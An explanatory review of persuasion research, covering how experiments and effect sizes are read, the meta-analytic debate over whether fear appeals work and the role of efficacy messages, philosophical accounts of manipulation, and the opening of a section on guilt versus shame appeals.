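# Fear, shame and group identity in persuasion, and whether warnings reduce it

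## What persuasion experiments measure

Persuasion is deliberately changing another person's mind through communication while that person remains free to refuse. Druckman (2022), in *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion*, takes this definition from the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe. The definition excludes force and accidental influence but allows appeals to emotion. A persuader can offer evidence, but can also frighten people, make them feel guilty or ashamed, or remind them which group they belong to.

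A fear appeal warns people of a danger and recommends a way to avoid it. For example, a cigarette packet might show a photograph of a diseased lung and the number of a helpline for quitting. A guilt appeal makes people feel bad about a particular thing they did or failed to do, as when a charity writes to lapsed donors that a child went without meals after their payments stopped. A shame appeal makes people feel bad about who they are. A poster might tell a father who smokes in the car that he is a bad parent and that other parents can see it. An identity appeal gives membership of a group as the reason to believe or do something. In an experiment by Klar that Druckman recounts, Democratic parents who read a message stressing their party became more supportive of social spending, whatever the size of the national deficit. When the message stressed that they were parents, they became less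 supportive.

### A typical experiment

During the 2016 US presidential campaign, Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, in *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, tested what happens when journalists correct a politician. Donald Trump had suggested in his convention speech that violent crime was rising steeply, while FBI figures showed a long decline. The researchers asked participants whom they supported, then randomly assigned each to read one of five texts. One group read an article about birdwatching, and another read a news story reporting Trump's claims. The other three groups read that story plus a fact-check. In two of these three versions, Trump's campaign chairman disputed the figures, and in one of those two he also accused the FBI of political motives. All participants then answered questions about crime and the candidates.

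Random assignment makes the comparison fair. Given enough people, it produces groups that start out alike in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else, so a later difference between them comes from the texts. The birdwatching group is the control group, which shows what people think when they haven't received a message on the subject. Many researchers ask the outcome question both before and after the message, because tracking each person's change makes small effects easier to detect.

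The fact-check made people's beliefs about crime more accurate, including those of Trump's supporters, even when the chairman had disparaged it. It had no measurable effect on their opinion of Trump.

### From belief to behaviour

A belief is something a person takes to be true, and an attitude is an overall evaluation, for or against. One common model, which Druckman sets out, treats an attitude as a weighted sum of evaluations:

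Attitude = Σ vᵢwᵢ, with the weights wᵢ adding up to 1.

Suppose a resident rates a planned housing development at +2 for the local economy and −3 for the environment, and gives the economy a weight of 0.6 and the environment 0.4. Her attitude is 1.2 − 1.2 = 0. A campaigner could persuade her that the environmental damage is only −1, which raises the total to +0.8. Or he could leave both ratings unchanged and talk about jobs until the economy's weight rises to 0.8 and the environment's falls to 0.2, for a total of +1.0. The crime result is unsurprising on this model, because whether Trump got a statistic right is one of many considerations and probably has little weight.

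A change in attitude often doesn't lead to a change in behaviour. Druckman describes experiments by Levine and Kline in which messages about the health and food risks of climate change raised support for clean energy policies. Messages of the same type made people less likely to join a climate advocacy group, apparently because talk of losses also reminded them how little time and money they had to spare. In another study, Druckman and Bolsen gave people arguments for or against carbon nanotubes, a material with uses in energy production. The arguments changed attitudes with or without a supporting scientific finding, but they changed people's stated willingness to use the material only when the finding was included, because it made people more certain of their view.

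Such willingness is an intention, and it too is an imperfect guide to behaviour. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, pooled 47 experiments that had succeeded in changing intentions and found that behaviour changed by a little over half as much. Surveys make the link look stronger than it is. Conner and Norman (2022), in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, report correlations of 0.40 to 0.48 between what people intend and what they later do (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). When experimenters change intentions and measure the resulting behaviour, the effects are only 0.08 to 0.18. Difficulty, competing goals and habit all make people less likely to act on their intentions, and intentions themselves change over time. Across seven studies of physical activity, the correlation was 0.60 for people whose intentions had stayed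 stable and 0.27 for the rest. Relying on self-reported behaviour also makes the link look stronger. In one review that Conner and Norman cite, intention and a sense of control together explained 31% of the variation in self-reported behaviour, but 20% when researchers measured behaviour objectively.

Even the ranking of messages can depend on which of the four outcomes a researcher measures. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with an AI system raised the signing of a real petition by 12.8 percentage points and also changed attitudes, but the two effects were uncorrelated. Instructing the system to supply information made it relatively more effective at changing attitudes, but not at getting signatures. A result on attitudes is therefore weak evidence about action.

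### Compared with what?

The result also depends on what the comparison group read. Comparing a message with no message, or with an unrelated article, shows whether it persuades at all. Comparing two versions of the message shows which persuades more. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, complain that readers keep confusing the two. If a frightening leaflet and a calm one both double the number of people who get vaccinated, the difference between them is zero even though both work very well.

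This confusion also appears in research summaries. A large review of fear appeals by Tannenbaum and colleagues averaged comparisons of strong threats with no message together with comparisons of strong threats with weak ones. O'Keefe and Hoeken excluded the review for that reason and used a later analysis of only the strong-against-weak comparisons.

### Reading an effect size

Outcomes come on scales of every sort, from seven-point ratings to sums of money. To put them on a common footing, researchers take the difference between two group averages and divide it by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals spread around their average. The result is called d. (A close relative, g, is d with a correction for small samples.)

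Take an attitude scale from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 25. The control group averages 50, the group that read the message averages 55, and d is 5/25 = 0.2. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, three other figures follow from d. Write Φ(x) for the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its centre:

- Φ(d) = 58% of the treated group score above the control average. Without any effect it would be 50%.
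- Φ(d/√2) = 56% is the chance that a random treated person outscores a random control person. A coin toss gives 50%.
- 2Φ(−d/2) = 92% is the overlap between the two curves.

The formulas and values come from Ventura-León's *Otras formas de entender la d de Cohen* (2018). At d = 0.5 the first two figures are 69% and 64%, and at d = 0.8 they are 79% and 71%. Textbooks follow the statistician Jacob Cohen in calling a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but Ventura-León notes that Cohen chose these values arbitrarily and warned about using them. The experiments that Webb and Sheeran pooled changed intentions by d = 0.66 and behaviour by d = 0.36.

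Other researchers report a correlation, r, between the message people received and how they ended up. For small effects and groups of equal size, d is about twice r, so an r of 0.10 is a d of 0.20. O'Keefe and Hoeken compare that to three points on an IQ scale. Nobody would notice it in a conversation, though it could settle a close election. (Experiments on whether people can spot manipulative or false items need other measures, from signal detection theory, that separate skill from a general habit of doubting.)

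### Averages, and what they hide

In a meta-analysis, a researcher collects the experiments on one question and averages their effect sizes, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. Publication bias skews the collection, and therefore the average, because experiments with striking results get published more easily than those that found little.

Publishing only statistically significant results inflates the average effect more when samples are small. The studies in O'Keefe and Hoeken's review had a median of 161 participants. With that many, r must be at least about 0.155 to be statistically significant. If the true value is 0.10, a typical experiment can reach significance only by overestimating it by at least half, and the published average will be too high if journals publish only the experiments that do. An experiment needs 780 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting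 an r of 0.10.

An average also doesn't show how much the effect varies from one use to the next. A 95% confidence interval gives the plausible range for the average, while a 95% prediction interval gives the plausible range for the effect in the next comparable study. The prediction interval is usually far wider because it includes the real variation between studies as well as the uncertainty about the average. Another hundred experiments would narrow the confidence interval but might barely change the prediction interval.

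In 48 experiments comparing strong threats with weak ones, the strong threats were more persuasive on average (mean r = 0.10, confidence interval 0.02 to 0.18). But the prediction interval, the range expected for the effect in a new case, runs from −0.40 to 0.55. If the effects follow a bell curve, the weaker threat would be more persuasive in roughly a third of new cases.

O'Keefe and Hoeken ran this analysis for 30 such choices, using 1,149 studies with 280,591 participants. The median of the 30 mean effects was r = 0.10. For 28 of the 30, the prediction interval included both positive and negative values. These are some of their results:

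| Choice | Experiments | Mean r | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong rather than weak threat | 48 | 0.10 | −0.40 to 0.55 |
| Danger shown as more severe | 55 | 0.12 | −0.11 to 0.33 |
| Audience shown as more vulnerable | 32 | 0.16 | −0.25 to 0.52 |
| Recommended action shown as more effective | 24 | 0.20 | −0.15 to 0.50 |
| Recommended action shown as easier to carry out | 21 | 0.20 | −0.14 to 0.50 |
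| Message tailored to the audience's culture | 67 | 0.07 | −0.22 to 0.36 |
| More evidence rather than less | 31 | 0.23 | 0.04 to 0.40 |

The only two choices whose intervals stayed above zero were giving more evidence and using a sales trick called disrupt-then-reframe. In this trick, the seller confuses the listener with an odd phrase, then immediately redescribes the offer in attractive terms. The disrupt-then-reframe result rests on 14 small experiments.

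O'Keefe and Hoeken say only that the form that works better on average "sometimes" does worse. The typical interval in their review ran from −0.16 to 0.37, which implies, by the same bell-curve reasoning, that this happens in between a fifth and a quarter of cases. The failure or success of a single campaign is therefore little evidence about a technique.

Because averaging over all conditions can hide how well a technique works under the right ones, O'Keefe and Hoeken also identified the condition under which each choice had its largest effect. For the 15 choices with enough data, the median gain in r over the same choice's average across all conditions was only 0.06, and 13 of the 15 prediction intervals still included both positive and negative effects. They could test only conditions that are easy to code from a published report, such as the medium or the sex of the audience, and they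 acknowledge that subtler ones may matter more. Their list covers threats thoroughly, but it doesn't include shame, and an analysis of guilt appeals had too few studies to qualify. The closest it comes to an identity appeal is cultural tailoring.

A subtler condition may be how hard people think. According to the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in 1986, people who are able and motivated to think about a message weigh its arguments, while others rely on shortcuts such as the speaker's credibility. Druckman cites an experiment by Arceneaux and Vander Wielen on whether federal or local government should control environmental policy. Participants who thought harder followed the arguments, while those who made less effort followed their party. On health care, a more prominent issue, even the low-effort participants followed the arguments.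 The model's weakness is its notion of a good argument. Researchers usually identify strong arguments by asking people which ones seem strong, so the claim that strong arguments persuade is nearly circular. O'Keefe also found that these ratings were no better than chance at identifying which of two messages was more persuasive.

### Persuasion and manipulation

An effect size, such as a d of 0.2, measures how much a message persuaded people, not whether the persuader used honest means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) begins with the example of Irving, who has failed to convince Tonya with reasons. He then makes her feel guilty, warns that her friends will scorn her, or dwells on something she fears until she gives in. Philosophers distinguish this kind of manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives reasons, and from coercion, which applies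 more pressure than anyone could reasonably be expected to resist, but they disagree about what makes something manipulation.

The view that manipulation bypasses reason fits best when the target does not notice the influence, but people usually notice a guilt trip. Widening the definition to cover every non-rational influence would include showing graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body to smokers who already know the facts, or a parent asking a child how she would feel if someone did that to her. Few people would call either one manipulative.

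Others treat manipulation as trickery. In Robert Noggle's version, the manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, attention or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. An emotion falls short when it does not suit the situation. This explains why an emotional appeal can be honest. Fear of a serious danger is fitting, and so may be Tonya's guilt if what she plans is seriously wrong. The same techniques become manipulative when the danger is trivial or the guilt undeserved. The account handles peer pressure and emotional blackmail badly, which can work without any false belief or misplaced feeling, because refusing would have bad consequences. To cover those cases, some philosophers define manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion. Others say it can be either trickery or pressure, but leave open what the two have in common.

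Defenders of the trickery view also disagree about whether manipulation means inducing a feeling that is in fact out of proportion or one that the manipulator herself regards as out of proportion. Suppose a health official sincerely overrates a danger and frightens the public about it. She has manipulated them under the first definition, but under the second she has only made a mistake.

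## Fear appeals

Health agencies have used fear for decades and still disagree about whether it works. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has praised the return on its advertisements featuring former smokers, while the Drug Free Action Alliance, a prevention group in Ohio, has published a guide to why scare tactics fail. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues cite both in *Appealing to Fear* (2015) to show how divided practitioners are. Researchers disagree less. Most accept that a frightening message can persuade people who believe they can do something about the danger, but they disagree about how it affects people who don't.

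### Why more fear might persuade less

In 1953 the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave high-school students illustrated talks on dental hygiene. Every version recommended the same tooth care, but some emphasized decay and infection much more than others. The mildest talk improved the students' reported habits most, and the most frightening one improved them least. Janis and Feshbach thought the frightened students had defended themselves against the talk instead of protecting their teeth. *Appeal to fear in health care* (2017) lists the defences they described: people stop paying attention, turn on the speaker and reject the arguments, or forget the message and play down the danger.

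Janis and his colleagues explained this by treating fear as a drive, like hunger. Fear is unpleasant, so people try one thing after another until it subsides, and they repeat whatever brought relief. The talk succeeds if a student calms down by brushing more carefully, but if thinking about something else calms him sooner, he learns to do that instead. On this account, persuasion should rise with fear up to a point and then fall, because a little fear gives people no reason to act and a lot of it makes avoidance the quickest relief.

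Reviews of later experiments mostly failed to find that persuasion falls at high levels of fear. They generally found that more frightening messages persuaded more, but Tannenbaum and colleagues point out that these reviews couldn't test the theory properly. Most experiments compare only two versions of a message, which isn't enough to show a curve, and combining experiments doesn't solve the problem because laboratories may differ in what they call mild or moderate fear. Tannenbaum and colleagues therefore looked for experiments with at least three levels of fear and compared the highest with the middle one. In 21 samples the difference was d = −0.05, with a confidence interval from −0.34 to 0.24. They interpret this as a plateau, where fear beyond a moderate level neither increases nor reduces persuasion. However, the interval is wide enough to fit a modest fall or a modest rise as well.

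Within a single person, persuasion may still rise and then fall as fear increases. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) mentions recent experiments that found this pattern when they measured changes within the same people instead of comparing separate groups, but there are too few of these experiments to average.

In 1970, Howard Leventhal's parallel process model replaced the single-drive explanation of fear's effects with two processes. Frightened people try to deal with the danger, which Leventhal called danger control, and with their feelings about it, which he called fear control. What helps with one needn't help with the other. A smoker who has just seen a photograph of a tumour can book a clinic appointment, which reduces the danger, or light a cigarette, which calms him but adds to the danger. He may well do both. The model explains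 how frightening messages could produce such different results, but it doesn't predict which process will dominate.

Ronald Rogers's protection motivation theory, published in 1975 and revised in 1983, named the beliefs that should decide it. Two concern the threat: how bad the outcome would be (severity) and how likely it is to happen to oneself (susceptibility). Another is response efficacy, the belief that the recommended action works. Rogers at first multiplied the three:

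Motivation to protect oneself = severity × susceptibility × response efficacy.

Because the terms multiply, motivation is zero if any one of them is zero. A woman who is certain that she will catch a disease and that it would kill her has no reason to get vaccinated if she thinks the vaccine is useless. The 1983 version added self-efficacy, the belief that one can carry out the action, and dropped the strict multiplication. It also included what people gain by not changing, such as the pleasure of smoking, and the drawbacks of changing.

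Rogers's theory helps campaigners decide what to write about, but it explains little about people who don't protect themselves. Someone who has never thought about a disease and someone who is terrified of it but sees no way to avoid it both score near zero on motivation to protect themselves, yet they need opposite messages. Fear itself also matters little in the theory, since a calm calculation of the odds would lead to the same decision. Kim Witte addressed both problems in her 1992 paper *Putting the fear back into fear appeals*.

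### Witte's two appraisals

Witte's extended parallel process model combines the beliefs Rogers identified with Leventhal's two kinds of control, and puts them in order. People first judge whether the threat is serious and whether it applies to them. If not, they stop there. If so, they become frightened, and the fear makes them consider whether the recommended action works and whether they can do it. They move to danger control if they believe both, and to fear control otherwise.

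Suppose a clinic writes to everyone over 50 in its district. It warns them that bowel cancer is a common cause of death at their age and often causes no symptoms until it is advanced. It adds that the enclosed test kit can find the cancer early, when treatment usually works, and takes a few minutes to use at home.

Martin agrees that cancer is a terrible disease, but he thinks it runs in other families and rates his own risk at almost nothing, so he throws the letter away without considering the kit. He is neither frightened nor defensive, an outcome known as "no response" in Witte's model.

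Ruth's colleague had bowel cancer last year, and the letter scares her. She believes that early treatment works and that she can manage the test, so she does it that evening and posts it. (Had she learned to treat frightening language as a mark of manipulation, she might have binned it.)

Paul is as scared as Ruth, but he believes that by the time a test finds anything it is too late, and the thought of taking the sample disgusts him. Since he sees no way to reduce the danger, he tries to reduce his fear by telling himself that clinics send these letters to drum up business, and he puts the kit in a drawer. Other people in his position avoid the subject or get angry at being pushed, a reaction psychologists call reactance.

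The clinic now considers adding photographs of surgery. These might help with Martin if they convinced him that people like him get the disease, but they would make Paul more defensive. Paul needs survival figures for cancers caught early and perhaps a less unpleasant kit. In Witte's model, the threat determines how strongly people react, and efficacy determines whether they try to reduce the danger or their fear.

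A researcher who only counts returned kits can't tell Martin from Paul. To test the whole model she would also have to measure fear and denial, and most experiments don't. What they can test is whether the effect of threat depends on efficacy. Let T be the threat in a message and E the efficacy, each either 0 (low) or 1 (high):

Outcome = b₀ + b₁T + b₂E + b₃TE.

Raising the threat changes the outcome by b₁ when efficacy is low and by b₁ + b₃ when it is high. Witte's model implies that b₃ is positive, and almost nobody in the field disputes that, but researchers disagree about b₁. Tannenbaum and colleagues distinguish two versions of the efficacy hypothesis. In the strong version, frightening people without giving them a way to avoid the threat makes things worse (b₁ is negative). In the weak version, frightening them has no effect or works less well than it would if they had a way to avoid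 it.

### What the largest review found

Tannenbaum and colleagues searched for experiments up to February 2015 and kept 127 of 430 candidate reports, about 9% of them unpublished. These reports covered 248 separate samples and 27,372 participants. Each experiment compared a group that received a frightening message with a group that received a less frightening message or none. If an experiment had several comparison groups, the researchers preferred one that received no message, then one that received a neutral message, then one that received a milder warning.

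O'Keefe and Hoeken objected to this mixture of comparisons. Where the comparison group got no leaflet, the estimated effect of fear also includes the effect of the leaflet's facts and recommendation.

The average effect was d = 0.29, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.35. That would put about 61% of the people who got the frightening message above the average of the comparison group. Tannenbaum (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, the doctoral dissertation behind the article, gives 0.27 for the same data. The dissertation uses a fixed-effects analysis, which assumes that the true effect is the same in every experiment and that results differ only by chance. The article uses a random-effects analysis, which lets the true effect vary between experiments. Fear appeals seemed to work better in collectivist cultures such as Japan's in the fixed-effects analysis, but that difference was not distinguishable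 from chance in the random-effects analysis, and neither were several findings about messages that mention death.

The following differences held up:

| Message or advice | Samples | Mean d | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the advice works or that people can follow it | 92 | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| No such statement | 154 | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Stresses both severity and susceptibility | 78 | 0.39 | 0.28 to 0.50 |
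| Stresses neither | 17 | 0.12 | −0.03 to 0.27 |
| Asks for a single action, such as a vaccination | 82 | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Asks for a repeated action, such as regular exercise | 166 | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 |

A writer stresses susceptibility by making the risk personal. One leaflet on breast cancer told all its readers that one woman in fourteen develops the disease, and added for some of them, "You also run that risk!" It stressed severity by saying that many women die of breast cancer while most patients with cancer of the uterus recover. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' data, stressing severity alone changed attitudes and intentions but had no clear effect on behaviour (interval −0.08 to 0.42). Stressing both severity and susceptibility did affect behaviour (0.24 to 0.63). This fits the case of Martin, who already knows that cancer is terrible and needs to hear that he could get it.

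Fear appeals work better for single actions than for repeated ones, and this gap is as large as the one between appeals with and without efficacy statements. Doing something once takes less effort, and most people can probably picture themselves getting one injection more easily than running three times a week for years, so the gap may be partly about self-efficacy. Tannenbaum and colleagues warn against reading too much into it. Nobody randomly assigned advice to be single or repeated, and vaccination campaigns differ from exercise campaigns in many other ways.

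Fear appeals also worked better on women. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of women in a sample, d rose by about 0.03, or 0.31 from an all-male to an all-female audience. Tannenbaum and colleagues predicted this from research suggesting that women are on average more concerned with preventing bad outcomes and men with pursuing good ones. As with the type of advice, this is a comparison across different experiments.

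The averages for individual topics ranged from 0.49 for alcohol and drugs (20 samples) down to 0.11 for driving safety (27 samples) and 0.06 for dental hygiene (14 samples), the first topic the field studied. The intervals overlap too much to say that any topic is really different. Carey, McDermott and Sarma (2013), in *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, pooled experiments with road-safety messages and found a correlation of 0.64 between receiving a message and feeling afraid. That corresponds to a d of about 1.7, which is very large for this research. Yet the 27 driving samples give no clear sign that the messages made people drive, or want to drive, more safely.

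Across all topics, too, frightening messages raised fear more than they changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour. In the 71 samples where researchers asked participants how afraid they felt, the effect on fear was d = 1.00, more than three times the messages' average effect on those other outcomes. Researchers did not measure fear in the other 177 samples. A photograph of a diseased lung can also arouse disgust, anger or shame, any of which might account for some of the persuasion that researchers attribute to fear.

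### What "no backfire" means

Tannenbaum and colleagues' most quoted conclusion is that they identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire. The average effect was not reliably below zero in any category they examined. The closest was a group of 18 samples in which the message mentioned death and asked people to give up something that supports their self-esteem, such as tanning. Its average was −0.11, with an interval from −0.41 to 0.18.

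A category can have a positive average and still contain many messages that made things worse. The review reports a statistic, Q = 1,287, that measures how much the 248 results differ from one another. If they differed only by chance, Q would be close to 247. A standard formula turns the excess into an estimate of the variance of the true effects, τ². For two groups of equal size, the denominator is roughly a quarter of the total number of participants:

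τ² ≈ (1,287 − 247) / (27,372 / 4) ≈ 0.15, so τ ≈ 0.39.

The true effects therefore spread around the average of 0.29 with a standard deviation of about 0.39. If they follow a bell curve, about 23% of them are below zero. This rough estimate is not far from the one-third implied by O'Keefe and Hoeken's prediction interval for strong versus weak threats. So although the review shows that nobody has found a type of fear appeal that reliably does harm, a particular campaign could still do harm.

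Bigsby and Albarracín estimate that only 23% of the variation between results is real, against 85% in the earlier review, although their review draws heavily on the same experiments. Their figure is probably too low. They seem to have calculated it from a mixed-effects model, whose weights already allow for real differences between experiments, which makes the leftover variation look small.

### Six experiments that crossed threat with efficacy

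Two years before the large review, Peters, Ruiter and Kok examined the same literature under much stricter rules in *Threatening communication* (2013). They accepted only experiments that tested every combination of high and low threat and efficacy, and that measured behaviour, not just attitudes or intentions. Six studies qualified, and in these, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high.

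Bigsby and Albarracín quote that review as finding an overall effect of threat on behaviour of d = 0.11, which is indistinguishable from zero, and an effect of d = 0.31 for high threat together with high efficacy. If the overall figure gives high and low efficacy roughly equal weight, the effect at low efficacy must have been about zero or slightly negative.

The strict rules avoid a problem in the analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues, which compares messages with and without an efficacy statement across experiments that also differ in topic and audience. Vaccination leaflets, for example, may be more likely to include such a statement, and people may also be easier to persuade about vaccination than about other topics. An experiment that assigns both threat and efficacy at random doesn't have this problem. But there are very few such experiments, and they provide less evidence than their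 number suggests because interactions are so hard to detect.

If half of an experiment's N participants get a high threat and half a low one, the standard error of the difference is about 2/√N in units of d. To estimate b₃, the researcher subtracts the effect of threat at low efficacy from its effect at high efficacy. Each of the four group averages then comes from only a quarter of the participants, and the standard error doubles to 4/√N. An experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect 2.8 times its standard error. Detecting an effect of threat of d = 0.3 therefore takes about 350 people, and detecting a difference of 0.3 between its effects at high and low efficacy takes about 1,400. The samples in the large review average 110 people.

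A typical experiment that finds no interaction is therefore weak evidence that there is none, and one that finds an interaction probably overestimates its size. This also matters for interpreting a 2007 review by de Hoog, Stroebe and de Wit, which tested for interactions between threat and response efficacy. According to Bigsby and Albarracín, the review found only small positive interactions, between 0.09 and 0.14, and none were statistically significant.

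Tannenbaum and colleagues' data include experiments that tested the same threat at different levels of efficacy. Smalec and Klingle urged people with bulimia to seek help, Smerecnik and Ruiter wrote about HIV, Wong and Cappella addressed smokers, and Wurtele and Maddux promoted exercise. The table gives the effect of the more frightening message in each, with the number of people in brackets.

| Experiment | Outcome | Low efficacy, or no efficacy message | High efficacy |
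|---|---|---|---|
| Smalec and Klingle, bulimia | Behaviour | −0.60 (22) | 1.40 (22) |
| Smerecnik and Ruiter, HIV | Intention | −0.19 (30) | 0.76 (30) |
| Wong and Cappella, smoking | Intention | −0.01 (277) | 0.81 (278) |
| Wurtele and Maddux, exercise | Intention | 1.42 (40) | 1.22 (40) |

The experiment with smokers is the most informative because it is by far the largest. Its frightening message had no effect at low efficacy and a large effect at high efficacy, as Peters and colleagues would expect. The bulimia experiment had only 22 people, so its apparent backfire (−0.60) is within the range of chance. The exercise experiment contradicts the theory, because threat had a very large effect on people who received no efficacy message. Chu's 1966 study is also hard to reconcile with the theory, because at low efficacy its most frightening version changed behaviour far more than the moderate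 one (d = 1.06, with 225 people).

Some of these experiments also used low-efficacy messages that undermined their own advice, which health agencies rarely do. Smalec and Klingle told readers that asking for help would "probably be pretty difficult", and Smerecnik and Ruiter pointed out that people can catch HIV even while using a condom. A real campaign that neglects efficacy usually just doesn't mention it, which may have a different effect.

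### Telling people that it works, or that they can do it

Earlier reviews grouped missing efficacy statements with discouraging ones, and statements that the advice works with statements that the reader can follow it. Bigsby and Albarracín made both distinctions. From 821 candidate papers they kept 84, with 158 comparisons and 19,736 participants. They counted only intentions and behaviour, not attitudes. The average effect was d = 0.31, about the same as in the larger review.

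They then classified each message as encouraging or discouraging about each type of efficacy, or as not mentioning it. For example, the statement that vaccination is the most effective protection against tetanus is encouraging about response efficacy. Telling computer users that they can easily avoid attacks if they remember to log out is encouraging about self-efficacy.

Only encouragement about response efficacy, which tells readers that the advice works, made a reliable difference. Fear appeals that contained it had an average effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for those without it. Assuring readers that they could follow the advice made no reliable difference, with an average effect of 0.29 when the assurance was included and 0.31 when it was not. Messages that contained both types of encouragement did not reliably outperform messages that contained neither, although both protection motivation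 theory and Witte's model call for the combination.

Discouraging messages didn't backfire on average either. Those that cast doubt on the advice had an effect of 0.23 (17 comparisons), and those that cast doubt on the reader's ability had an effect of 0.09, which can't be distinguished from zero (10 comparisons). This is weak evidence against the strong version of the efficacy hypothesis, because there are few such messages and many of the results concern intentions.

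Bigsby and Albarracín also looked at the 15 papers in which researchers had varied efficacy information within the experiment. Among frightening messages, they compared those with encouraging efficacy information to those without it and found a difference of d = 0.79 over 19 comparisons and 2,166 people. The difference was 0.73 when the message only said that the advice works and 0.81 when it also said that the reader could follow it, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Taken at face value, adding encouraging efficacy information to a frightening message has a larger effect than making a milder message more frightening. However, small experiments tend to overestimate effects, and these comparisons averaged 114 people each.

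Bigsby and Albarracín advise always stating that the recommended action works, which any author, human or AI, can do in a sentence. The finding that self-efficacy information adds nothing is much less secure. Only one of the 84 papers, by Wurtele and Maddux, had varied self-efficacy information separately from response efficacy. Bigsby and Albarracín also acknowledge that the self-efficacy messages may simply have been weaker. A sentence can convince people that a vaccine works because they have no experience of their own to set against it, but "you can do it" is unlikely to outweigh a smoker's experience of failing to quit four times. In that case, self-efficacy could matter a great deal even though sentences about it have almost no effect.

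None of this shows that the fear is necessary. An agency could describe the remedy without the frightening part. Bigsby and Albarracín mention that Nabi, Roskos-Ewoldsen and Carpentier tested this approach in one experiment. Men who considered themselves well informed about the subject were more persuaded by efficacy information alone than by a strong or a weak fear appeal. Women who considered themselves well informed responded about equally to all three messages.

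### The argument over smokers

In *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* (2018), Kok, Peters and colleagues concluded that the evidence does not support positive effects of fear appeals, and complained that health psychologists still promote them. They argued that confronting people with the consequences of their behaviour changes it only in rare circumstances, because people who doubt their ability to cope react defensively.

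The pictures on cigarette packets are the most common fear appeals in the world, so much of the debate is about smokers. Malouff (2018), in *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?*, reconstructs the argument against them from two premises: no convincing experiment shows that fear appeals work on people who lack high self-efficacy, and smokers have low self-efficacy for quitting. The conclusion is that the pictures frighten the people who are least able to act on the warning.

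*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* (2021) lists the seven published replies to their paper. In one, *Investigating Belief Falsehood*, White and Albarracín (2018) answered that laboratory experiments do show fear appeals changing behaviour. Malouff agreed that experiments are good evidence and that behaviour is the most important outcome. But he disputed how much self-efficacy smokers lack and which methods can establish causes, and he thought the critics had neglected prevention. That last point considerably limits the critics' argument, because doubts about being able to quit can't make a teenager defensive if she has never smoked.

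A small number of people wrote most of this literature. Albarracín co-wrote both reviews that favour fear appeals and one of the replies. Peters, Ruiter and Kok wrote the 2013 review and helped write the later critique. The two groups have read largely the same experiments, and three differences in how they count explain most of the disagreement.

The outcome in the larger review is an average of attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Tannenbaum and colleagues justify this by showing that the three move closely together, but they could check this in only the 17 samples that measured all three, and 170 samples measured just one. Webb and Sheeran found that intentions change more easily than behaviour. Some of the behaviour is self-reported. In the bulimia experiment, for instance, researchers asked people whether they had sought help because of the message, though other studies used medical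 records.

Tannenbaum and colleagues found an effect of d = 0.21 across 154 samples whose messages contained no efficacy statement, and took this as proof that fear works without efficacy. But some readers may already believe they can act. If half of them do and respond with d = 0.42, while the other half don't respond at all, the average is 0.21. The average would be the same if every reader responded with d = 0.21, so the result doesn't show whether fear works on readers who don't think they can act.

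The choice of participants adds to this problem, because 145 of the 248 samples consisted of university students and the average age was about 23. Students are probably more confident than most people that they can change their habits, and they have had less time to try and fail. The average effect was 0.34 for students and 0.14 for samples of the general population. The difference isn't statistically reliable, but it is in the direction Kok and colleagues would predict.

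The third difference is the standard of proof. Kok and colleagues want experiments that vary threat and efficacy independently and measure behaviour, and they treat the lack of them as a reason to stop using fear. Their opponents think it is reasonable to keep using fear because hundreds of less perfect experiments show a positive average effect, with no category in which fear reliably backfires. The claim that fear appeals have no positive effects is hard to reconcile with the average effects of about 0.3 in both large reviews, even if part of that comes from the information in the messages. But Kok and colleagues are right that there is very little evidence on whether fear changes the behaviour of people who doubt that they can act.

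The disagreement hardly matters for the clinic with the bowel cancer letter, since both sides would advise it to explain that early treatment works and to make the test easy. It matters more for cigarette packets, where quitting is hard whatever warning is printed. The most useful experiment would randomly assign smokers who doubt they can quit to a frightening or a plain warning, and later test whether they still smoke.

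## Shame and guilt appeals

A smoker who ignores a photograph of a diseased lung may react differently to a warning that her smoke harms her children, because the danger is to someone else and she is causing it. She may feel guilty about smoking in the kitchen and smoke on the balcony instead. Or she may feel ashamed of being a bad mother, which gives her nothing specific to do and a good reason to stop reading. Psychologists usually advise campaigners to appeal to guilt rather than shame. In experiments, guilt appeals have on average about two-thirds the effect of fear appeals. There are very few experiments on shame, and the clearest evidence that it changes behaviour comes from letters that threatened to tell the recipients' neighbours what they had done.

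### One act or the whole person

People feel guilt when they blame themselves for one act, and shame when they blame themselves for who they are. Duhachek, Agrawal and Han (2012), in *Guilt Versus Shame*, describe guilty people as eager to fix the damage, for example by apologising. Ashamed people feel small and powerless and doubt that they could make amends, so they try to manage the feeling instead. They often do this by withdrawing, much as Paul did when he put the bowel cancer kit in a drawer.

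Agrawal and Duhachek (2010), in *Emotional Compatibility and the Effectiveness of Antidrinking Messages*, distinguish shame from guilt differently. They say shame comes from seeing oneself through other people's eyes, and guilt from realising that one has hurt somebody. The two distinctions often coincide, but they can differ. Researchers use the word "shame" both for a man who thinks himself decent but dreads being caught cheating on his taxes, and for a woman who despises herself for something nobody will ever learn about.

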